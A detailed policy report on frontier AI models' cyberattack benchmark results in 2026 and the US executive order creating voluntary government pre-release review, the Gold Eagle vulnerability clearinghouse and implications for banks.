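Other models soon caught up with Mythos Preview. Over the summer, CAISI (2026) reported on a joint assessment with AISI in which four publicly released models completed The Last Ones. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the strongest American models gained full control with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. The testers had switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary customers can do with these models.

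That assessment focused on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to let anyone download. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6. It did not gain full control with any of the ExploitBench flaws, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the new gap held, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, but AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat such a large jump. Open models were already much cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2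 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although neither got as far as Opus 4.6.

OpenAI made the largest recent gain. The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks in which only a complete success counts. Epoch lists scores of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5, its June successor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for OpenAI's September model and 27% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

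As the models improve, existing tests are becoming less able to measure their abilities. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that several groups were building more realistic tests. AISI had promised in April to add active defenders and live monitoring to its simulated networks, but none of the posts listed on its blog through late October announced results from such a test. Banks therefore still had little public evidence of how these models would perform against a network that security staff were monitoring.

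## April to 21 May 2026: the push for government review and the postponed signing

The push for government review began before anyone had published an outside test of Claude Mythos Preview. About a week before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of large technology companies, according to Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

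Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describe what is probably the same call. Vance, alarmed in part by a White House briefing, told the executives that attackers with such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI.

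The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of its response to Mythos. Officials refused on security grounds to let Anthropic give the model to several dozen more organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and noted that officials had not looked as hard at OpenAI's plans to widen access to its own.

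The public learned of a broader plan on 4 May, when the New York Times reported that Trump was considering an executive order on the oversight of new models. According to Axios' summary in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), a group of executives and officials would design the process, which might include a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them.

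### From drug approval to a voluntary scheme

The strictest option was compulsory vetting of every new model. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some officials wanted this but does not name them. Of the senior officials, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser who had confirmed the bank meeting, came closest to arguing for it in public.

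On 6 May Hassett told Fox Business that developers should release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a new drug to be sold in the United States only after its maker has shown in trials that it is safe and works. Hassett thought it "really quite likely" that testing would extend to all AI companies. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the government would require companies to undergo the testing.

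The comparison had practical problems. A drug trial measures what a drug does to patients, but the harm an AI model can do depends on who uses it and how well their targets have patched their software. The FDA also gets its power from Congress, and no comparable law covers AI models. A president can direct agencies but cannot create such a power by executive order alone.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on X the same day, writing that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would leave safe deployment to "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation, told Ramkumar and colleagues that the drug model would upend Trump's pro-growth policy on AI.

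Other officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, according to Mitchell's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). The government would not need a new licensing law for this, because any customer can set terms for what it buys. But the condition would affect only developers who wanted federal business, and it would have put less pressure on Anthropic, which the Pentagon was already trying to drop.

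Cairncross's office was working on a related plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. This could have kept unsafe AI out of public offices, but it would have done little to protect a bank being attacked with somebody else's model.

That left a voluntary scheme, in which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. Cairncross helped to draft it with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary. Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign it. By 18 May even the officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval, Axios reported.

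The voluntary scheme probably prevailed because it needed no new law, fitted the administration's dislike of regulation, and required little change from the leading developers, who were already letting the government test their models. Sources at those companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", so the talk of compulsory vetting may have made them more willing to accept the voluntary version. The drafters also tried to reassure sceptics by writing that nothing in the section on new models authorised compulsory licensing.

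### The Commerce Department's agreements and the fight over testing

On 5 May, the day before Hassett's interview, the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had still not released. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals would not keep testers from seeing what a model could do. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

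CAISI took the announcement down from the department's website on Friday 8 May, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). On Monday, Reuters reporter Rozen found an error message at the old address, which later redirected to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House answered Reuters' questions. The Washington Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The agreements seem to have survived, since Insurance Journal described them later that month as part of a continuing programme.

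The removal came during a quarrel over which part of the government should test models. Cairncross had proposed a new centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who described the dispute as a "knife fight".

The intelligence agencies were well suited to at least part of the work. Kahn noted that CAISI's experts may lack the secret information or advanced hacking knowledge needed to judge some of the risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and hacks foreign networks for the US government, has both, and Defense One (2026) reported that the agency had already been testing Mythos. Uren agreed that the agencies should be involved but did not want them in charge, because models might also help people make biological or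 chemical weapons, which are outside the NSA's expertise.

Tech Policy Press made the more basic objection that if the NSA tests a model in secret and the developer then sells it, the public does not learn what the agency knows about the model's capabilities. That knowledge gives the government an advantage over its adversaries, but nobody has shown that the model is safe to release.

The intelligence agencies had gained the advantage by 19 May, when officials shared a summary of the order with industry. The NSA would have the final say on which models the order covered. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that some people in the industry had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews.

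### Ninety days or fourteen

Developers and officials also disagreed about how long the government should have a model before its release. *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*, by Gold and Holmes, reported on 21 May that one draft allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted 14. Axios had written the day before that developers would share their models "at least 90 days" ahead, which would have made 90 days the minimum instead of the maximum. The Washington Post's version is more likely to be right, because the Post saw a draft that said "up to", whereas Axios worked from a summary.

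The case for a long review was that flaws take time to find and even longer to repair. Open-source developers who had patched flaws found by Mythos Preview had taken two weeks on average. If a 14-day review had found a similar flaw on its first day, the patch would have arrived about when the model went on sale, and banks would still have had to test and install it.

The arguments against government review concerned competition and the reviewers' capacity. GPT-5.5 had followed Mythos Preview by only sixteen days, so a company that waited 90 days could easily lose its lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supported the order but acknowledged that, in a voluntary scheme, only the companies that took part would face this risk.

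They also cited Chilson's point that developers had recently released six models within three months. At 90 days per review, the government would have had about six models under review at any time. At 14 days, it would have had about one (6 × 14/90 ≈ 0.9). The real numbers would have been lower, because only the most capable models would have qualified.

In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a technology industry source asked whether a company could share its model with allied governments during the American review. The question mattered to banks because much of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from Britain's AI Security Institute. The order Trump eventually signed allowed 30 days for the review, according to Fortune (2026).

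### Those who wanted more, and those who would have settled

On 18 May, more than 60 of Trump's conservative supporters asked him in an open letter to go further. The best-known signatory was Steve Bannon, an adviser in Trump's first term who now hosts a political podcast. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter, and Gizmodo noted that many of the signatories were pastors.

They wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before release, and compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. The risks they listed included attacks on critical infrastructure, manipulation of financial markets, biological weapons and threats to elections. Bannon had been warning about AI for over a year, mainly because of its effect on jobs, so his campaign began long before the alarm over banks.

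The letter came too late to shape the draft, and the order did not move closer to its demands. The letter did show that Trump could lose support on the right by doing too little. Kahn cites a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, published the poll on 22 May, so it cannot have affected the decision on 21 May. People also tend to support safety testing when a pollster asks about it, but may not care enough to change their vote.

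OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the voluntary scheme. OpenAI had gone further in the week before the planned signing, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had called for some version of CAISI's testing to become "sort of a required thing at a national level". The two companies had little to lose from these positions, because they already gave CAISI their models and a national requirement would have put their competitors under the same obligation.

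The main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency but still had influence with him. *Silicon override* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, gives the fullest account of his arguments and of the replies from officials who had worked on the order.

Sacks argued that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice, because companies would feel they needed the government's permission to release anything. The draft's disclaimer ruled out a formal licence but not informal pressure. After the administration's treatment of Anthropic, a developer might well hesitate to refuse a government request. However, officials had pressured Anthropic without any such order. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had described the existing arrangement as "opaque and essentially lawless", according to Frazier and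 Rozenshtein.

He also warned that the reviews would delay small updates. The drafters answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. But it can be hard to say which updates are minor. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was a small change to GPT-5.5, yet it had alarmed officials.

Sacks's third worry was that a future administration might abuse the system. Officials replied that the order would not bind a future president. They were right, as Trump had shown by revoking Biden's AI order. But a later president would find it easier to make an existing system compulsory than to build a new one.

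Sacks's main argument to Trump was that reviews would slow American developers and could end the country's lead over China. Some officials cited China as a reason to have reviews, arguing that without them it could use the new models against the United States.

### 20 and 21 May

The White House planned the signing for the afternoon of Thursday 21 May and invited the heads of the leading technology companies only the day before. NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* reports that a guest list began to circulate on Wednesday afternoon. Officials were still arguing late that night about how burdensome the order would be.

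Earlier in the week, Cairncross, Kratsios and Scharf had taken Sacks through the text. He told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter review. On Wednesday night he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks had made the call "unbeknownst to anybody" and had "derailed it".

The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The White House apologised to the guests by email and promised to contact them about a new date.

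The role of Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, is less clear. Axios reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, early enough to influence him. According to *Silicon override*, Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later, on Thursday afternoon, and then told his staff that the order could not go forward. Musk wrote on X that he had talked to Trump only after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order".

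If the Post's timing is right, neither man's call caused the postponement, because Trump had already announced it. The calls could still have hardened his view and made a quick new date less likely. Semafor, also relying on people familiar with the matter, credited Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks together with persuading the White House, and said they had found sympathetic officials in Vance's office and in the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs. The evidence for Sacks's role is much firmer than for the other two, because several outlets' sources agree about his call and its timing.

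### Why Trump postponed it

Trump gave one reason in public, competition with China. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that AI was creating many jobs and that the order "could have been a blocker". He did not say which parts he disliked or how a voluntary review would slow anyone down.

Trump's explanation fits the reports of lobbying, because the danger of losing to China was also Sacks's main argument that morning. Trump may have sincerely held this view already and needed only a reminder. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who fear disaster from AI. The source evidently disliked the order too, so this account of Trump's motives may partly reflect what the source wanted to be true.

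Four people told Cai and colleagues that the signing was also delayed partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send less senior people. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a similar account of the guest list, citing sources. A Low turnout would have spoiled the photographs, and the White House had already postponed the signing several times, according to Gold and Holmes.

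Poor attendance explains the change of date, but not why Trump criticised the text or why the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30 by the time he signed on 2 June. The shorter period is close to what Sacks and some of the companies had been asking for, which suggests that their complaints mattered more than the low turnout.

### How much the banks' alarm counted

Binkley and O'Brien inferred that the push for vetting came from alarm in banking. They did not quote an official who cited the banks as the reason for the order, and timing alone does not prove that the alarm caused the push.

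Officials' public statements were more general. Hassett spoke of harm to "the American businesses or the American government". Bessent talked about balancing innovation and safety, and Vance did much the same at a press briefing on 19 May. Neither Bessent nor Vance singled out banks in these remarks.

Vance's private warning to the AI companies is better evidence, because he reportedly named small-town banks, hospitals and water plants as possible victims. But the call seems to have taken place before Bessent met the bank chiefs. If so, senior officials were worried about banks before they gathered the bankers to discuss Mythos, and the government at first warned the banks rather than the other way round.

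The draft's contents also suggest concern about the banks. It named them, along with hospitals, as places that needed better defences, and it gave the Treasury the lead in a new clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. CISA would have been the obvious choice, and the technology industry source who spoke to Axios could not see what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that choosing the Treasury might reflect Bessent's "outsized" influence on AI policy since Mythos. This is plausible, since Bessent had warned the banks, joined Vance's call and met Amodei. CISA's staff cuts are another possible reason.

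The review of new models is easier to explain without reference to the banks. The NSA wanted early access to the models for its own purposes. Tech Policy Press reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have it. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said some of the work on testing had begun before Mythos, although this concerned the Pentagon's plan for AI in government offices.

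The White House also had political motives. Sources told Mitchell that it was worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks before the midterm elections in November 2026. They may have meant attacks on the election itself or the political damage from any large attack shortly before it. The administration also wanted Congress to pass a national AI law that would override state laws, and an industry source said that Democrats became more willing to negotiate after hearing about the vetting plan.

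The banks also had no obvious reason to care most about review, because they had asked for access. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* describes community bankers who worried about defending themselves against Mythos while large banks got an early look at it. A government test would help them only if somebody then passed on the results, the patches or the model. Concern about banking therefore probably did more to shape the Treasury's role and the plan to give infrastructure operators early access than to bring about the review.

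## 22 May to 2 June 2026: what the draft and the signed order gave government and banks

Politico published the rejected draft on 22 May, the day after Trump called off the signing. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* has the full draft, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the official text of the order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two nearly identical. The only large cut was to the government's time with a new model, from 90 days to 30, though news reports often described the signed order as scaled back.

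WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, with reviving the order. She worked on it with Bessent and Cairncross. Executives at several large AI companies had told officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. On Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House, with David Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window and gave his approval that night. He signed the order in private the next day, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

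### The clearinghouse and the Treasury's lead

The draft and the signed order both start with defence. By 2 July, 30 days after the signing, the Pentagon had to prioritise protecting its own systems, and CISA had to issue directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies. CISA's directives bind only those agencies, so the order put no new duty on banks. Another section required prosecutors to prioritise using existing laws against crimes committed with AI.

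The Treasury also had until 2 July to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse would keep groups from unknowingly searching the same software, find and confirm flaws, and decide which repairs and patches should come first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that it opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The clause on the clearinghouse gives the Treasury no power to make a software company write a patch or a bank install one.

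The Treasury's leading role should help banks. ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) describes the department as the government's lead cybersecurity partner for financial services, and the OCC is one of its bureaus. Treasury officials know how a failed payment system could harm other banks, so they will probably give flaws in banking software high priority.

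The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw the choice of the Treasury as a sign of Bessent's influence and of how much the administration cared about the financial sector (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*). Matthew Ferren was less flattering, suggesting that the Treasury may be one of the few places with enough capacity left (Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*).

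Critics doubted that the Treasury had the skills to lead. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, Nicholas Leiserson called its lead role "deeply concerning" because neither AI nor cybersecurity is one of its core competencies. The Treasury must consult CISA and the NSA, which have more of that expertise, but need not follow their advice. Bessent defended the order before a Senate committee on 3 June, FedScoop (2026) reported.

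Sara Ann Brackett raised a more specific problem in deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a set of ten short reactions from the Atlantic Council. The government's existing National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to CVE entries, had a very large backlog. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were duplicating some of the work, and an inspector general had just criticised the overlap and the lack of money. Brackett expected a third agency without new funds to add to the confusion. That agency's role overlaps only partly with the database, which describes known flaws but does not organise their repair.

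Banks also had their own body, FS-ISAC, for sharing warnings about attacks. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled how the clearinghouse would fit with FS-ISAC. A bank that reports a vulnerability in its systems wants assurance that the report won't be used in a lawsuit. A 2015 law on sharing such information had lapsed in 2025, and its latest extension ran only to 30 September 2026.

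The order provided no new money. It directed the White House budget office to check whether existing grants could fund AI tools that detect flaws, although software developers were already struggling to repair the flaws AI had found. CISA faced a proposed budget cut of $707 million, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

### The classified test

Under the section on new models, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August to create a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, not the Treasury, decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

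Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. A secret threshold is harder to justify. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covers the model they are training. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made this objection in a comment quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

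Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested there that the NSA could keep a private set of tasks and let anyone submit a model for scoring. He wanted CAISI, the civilian testing office, at the centre of the scheme, partly because European customers may distrust a model that an American spy agency has examined first.

Sacks said after the signing that officials had agreed to cover only big jumps in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not routine updates such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The order's text has no such limit. If the threshold is fixed, every model that scores above it is covered, however little it improves on the one before. Since other models caught up with Mythos Preview over the summer, a threshold at its level would soon have covered many of the leading companies' new models unless the NSA kept raising it.

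It is also unclear what the NSA should test. Vinh Nguyen, writing alongside Ferren, noted that a model can look unremarkable by itself but become a powerful attack tool inside an automated system. Experiments by Aisle and others support this. But the NSA would not have enough experts to test every combination of model and system.

### When government, partners and the public would get a model

Many news reports got the sequence of events wrong. Before the planned signing, The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*, relying on Reuters, reported that developers would show models to the government 90 days before public launch and that banks would get early access. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the period as "at least 90 days".

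The draft actually says up to 90 days, counted back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive the model early. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. The Washington Times (2026) was one of the few outlets to describe this correctly. After the signing, Fortune and WIRED both still wrote, incorrectly, that the government's 30 days came before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* corrected such accounts.

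Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 September, the NSA has already designated it, and the government uses all the time available. Suppose also that the trusted partners then have the model for 60 days before the public does. The 60-day figure is hypothetical, because neither the draft nor the signed order gives one.

| Who gets the model | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 September | 1 September |
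| Trusted partners | 30 November | 1 October |
| Public | 29 January | 30 November |

In this example the public waits 150 days under the draft and 90 under the signed order. If the partners had the model for only one day, the public would wait 91 days under the draft and 31 under the signed order. If the developer never released it more widely, there would be no public release date. Anthropic had not promised to release Mythos Preview itself, and Just Security suggested that the government and a developer might likewise keep a model among a few partners indefinitely.

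Two other delays could move every date in the table. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that the order sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered, or to give its view on the partners. But a developer could run the government's review alongside its own final tests, in which case the review might add no time.

Mythos Preview's dates help explain why developers disliked the longer window. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so a 30-day review could have begun on 8 March without delaying anyone. A 90-day review would have had to begin on 7 January, almost seven weeks before Anthropic's staff first used the model on 24 February. With a full 90-day review, Anthropic's partners would have had to wait until late May at the earliest.

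The partners include the companies that write the patches, so a longer government review can also delay repairs. Mowshowitz worried that the 30-day window might shut out security teams at Google and Microsoft, as well as Britain's AI Security Institute.

Neither text specifies what officials should do with a model while they have it. WIRED reported that officials would look for and address vulnerabilities, but the order does not require them to tell the software's developers what they find. The NSA may prefer to keep some flaws secret for its own hacking. Jen Roberts, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, expected the tests to give the United States a significant intelligence advantage over time. The clearinghouse would be the obvious way to pass flaws on, but no clause connects it to the review.

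### What banks could expect

Community banks are the only banks that either text mentions, and they appear in a clause separate from the early-access scheme. That clause directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, which can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". It lists "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of operators. The clause sets no deadline for community banks to get such models, so the banks might get them after the public does.

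Neither text names large banks, though they also operate critical infrastructure, so CISA could presumably help them under the same clause. But a large bank could be sure of getting a model before the public only if the developer and the government chose it as a trusted partner. It would have a good case, because the partnerships are meant partly to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the Treasury helps to design the scheme.

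But the order has no criteria for choosing partners and no minimum number of banks. Just Security noted that the law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances. That is easier for a large bank with lobbyists in Washington than for a small one. A bank that officials passed over could not sue them under the order, because its final section says it creates no enforceable rights.

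Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned before the signing that this power would let officials pick winners and losers, and that organisations left out might be less prepared for new attacks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeated Wiles's line that the administration was not picking winners and losers, although giving only some organisations early access to a model requires someone to choose them.

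Many small banks would also struggle to use a model if they got one. Safa Shahwan Edwards, in the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, welcomed the clause on tools but saw no matching investment in training. Small banks often buy their technology from outside firms, so they might gain more if one of those firms became a trusted partner. The order would allow this but does not mention it.

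The bankers' associations were still pleased. The Independent Community Bankers of America thanked the administration for naming community banks and for adopting parts of a joint action plan, which had called for a voluntary clearinghouse (ICBA (2026)). This is some of the best evidence that banks influenced the wording, although a lobby group has an interest in claiming credit. The clauses on community banks and the clearinghouse were already in the May draft, so any influence on them came before the postponement.

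Rob Nichols, who heads the American Bankers Association, was "particularly encouraged" by the clearinghouse, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026). He said its success would depend on whether organisations of all sizes got timely information they could act on. The remarks quoted there do not mention trusted partners. His emphasis makes sense because a bank can't patch a supplier's software itself, so a confirmed report of a flaw and a finished patch would help most banks more than early access to a model.

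### Sacks and the cut to 30 days

The other notable difference BGR found is that the draft told officials to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary through that director. CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce agency, so the change gave the department a more senior voice in the quarrel with the intelligence agencies. But Commerce still had only an advisory role, and the NSA kept its power to designate models.

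A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* also credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with pushing for the sentence on licensing.

The two texts suggest that the postponement won Sacks much less than the source claimed. The rejected draft was already voluntary and had an identical sentence on licensing, so if Sacks won those points, he did so before 21 May. The definition of a covered model did not change either. Of the gains the source listed, only the shorter window was new in the signed order.

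Sacks called that change a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying new models. The dates of Mythos Preview partly support him. But in May he had argued that a voluntary review could become compulsory, and that argument applies equally to a 30-day review and a 90-day one. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Ball, who considered the order a mistake, agreed that the concession was very small.

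Whether 30 days is enough depends on how long it takes to fix a flaw once it is found. If officials reported a flaw on the first day and the patch took the usual two weeks, a bank would have about 16 days to test and install it before the partners got the model. A flaw found in the third week would probably still be unpatched by then, though the partners' own period could add time before the public release. Raul Brens Jr., also writing for the Atlantic Council, noted that the government took roughly two months to coordinate its response to Mythos, and wondered whether 30 days would be enough for institutions that already struggle to move quickly.

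The law firm Jones Walker was harsher, arguing that if the review did important safety work, cutting it by two thirds would have sacrificed much of that work, so the administration must have seen the window mainly as harmful to competitiveness. Those who lobbied against it probably did see it that way. But the first month of review may well be the most useful, since Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws within a few weeks.

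### A change of policy or a gesture

Experts disagreed about how much the order changed, partly because of its sentence on licensing, which states that nothing in the section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks overstated its effect when he said it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. Agencies cannot treat the section as permission to require licences, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. And as Just Security argued, Trump was giving up a power he did not have anyway.

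The best argument for calling the order a gesture is that it asked developers for little they were not already doing. CSIS pointed out that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, and that the order mostly extended this practice to more agencies. Jones Walker thought the order looked like oversight but lacked "the ability to say no". Even if the NSA found that a model could break into well-defended banks, the developer could release it the next day.

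Arnold & Porter made a good case that the administration's approach had shifted. The administration had revoked Biden's AI order and resisted new rules, but now it wanted a classified government review of the most capable models, and lobbying did not change that plan. The firm overstated its case when it wrote that this put the government into the development process for the first time, because CAISI had been testing unreleased models since 2024. It also noted that the order does not mention any consequences for developers who refuse, which leaves agencies free to create incentives, such as favouring participants when they award contracts.

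Mowshowitz went further and called the scheme a licensing requirement in practice, because no leading developer would dare to refuse. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the White House's veto on wider access to Mythos make his claim plausible. Much of the government's power over developers therefore existed already, and the order mainly added a procedure, with named agencies and a time limit on one stage. Chilson disliked the gaps in that procedure but thought it might be better than the informal arrangement.

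Just Security had a different reason for rejecting the idea of a shift. It saw the order as typical of an administration that prefers private deals to published rules. It expected the leading AI companies to benefit because they would help write the framework. Smaller developers, and the banks and hospitals that needed protection, had no guaranteed part in writing it.

Ferren judged the order by whether defenders could repair flaws before attackers had similar models. He thought the order might help in the short term, but he noted that finding flaws is often the easy part and that many operators of critical infrastructure still fail at basic security. Criminals might also keep buying stolen passwords because that is cheaper than using AI to build new exploits. A company in China would have no reason to ask the NSA for a review, and could end the defenders' head start by releasing a comparable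 model.

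## June to December 2026: how the order was carried out

Trump's order of 2 June gave officials until 2 July to strengthen federal defences and form the clearinghouse, and until 1 August to create the classified test and the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Ten days after the signing, the government used a different legal power to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which made it harder to believe that a developer could safely refuse a review.

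### What officials did by the deadlines

CISA was the first to act, and by 14 June it had issued a directive that changes how civilian agencies decide what to patch. Agencies had relied mainly on CISA's list of flaws that attackers were already using. They must now weigh risks more broadly, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CISA Issues Binding Operational Directive to Change Federal Government's Vulnerability Management Approach* (2026). The directive was probably a response to the order, which called for directives of this kind. The change makes sense if AI can produce an exploit within hours, because attackers may then do damage with a flaw before it reaches the list.

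The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, became public on 14 July, twelve days after its deadline. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, so the Treasury may have formed it on time and publicised it later.

| Task | Deadline | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directives for civilian agencies | 2 July | One directive by 14 June |
| Clearinghouse | 2 July | Launch announced on 14 July |
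| Classified test and threshold | 1 August | Neither is public |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Finished on time, according to the White House, but not published |

### How a flaw passes through Gold Eagle

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with help from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day. CISA has since taken on at least some of the technical work. On 14 August, CISA and the Treasury introduced the software that receives and sorts the reports.

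Reports from outside the government arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The government also looks for flaws itself, and a senior White House official told reporters in July that it would use closed models to do so, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Pentagon, one of Gold Eagle's partners, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk at the time.

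The software first checks whether a reported flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. Duplicates are a growing problem because many teams now run similar models on the same popular programs. Automated tools then rank the reports and pass them to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the Carnegie Mellon institute that has long helped researchers and developers deal with flaws privately. A report that meets the requirements for this private process becomes a case in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

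The official also described a team of government and industry engineers who would decide which flaws were most urgent and work on repairs, trying to limit the risk to companies installing the patches. That matters to banks because a hasty patch can cause an outage. Officials described the ranking only in general terms, so it is unclear how the team would compare, for example, a moderate flaw in a payment system with a severe one in a program few people use.

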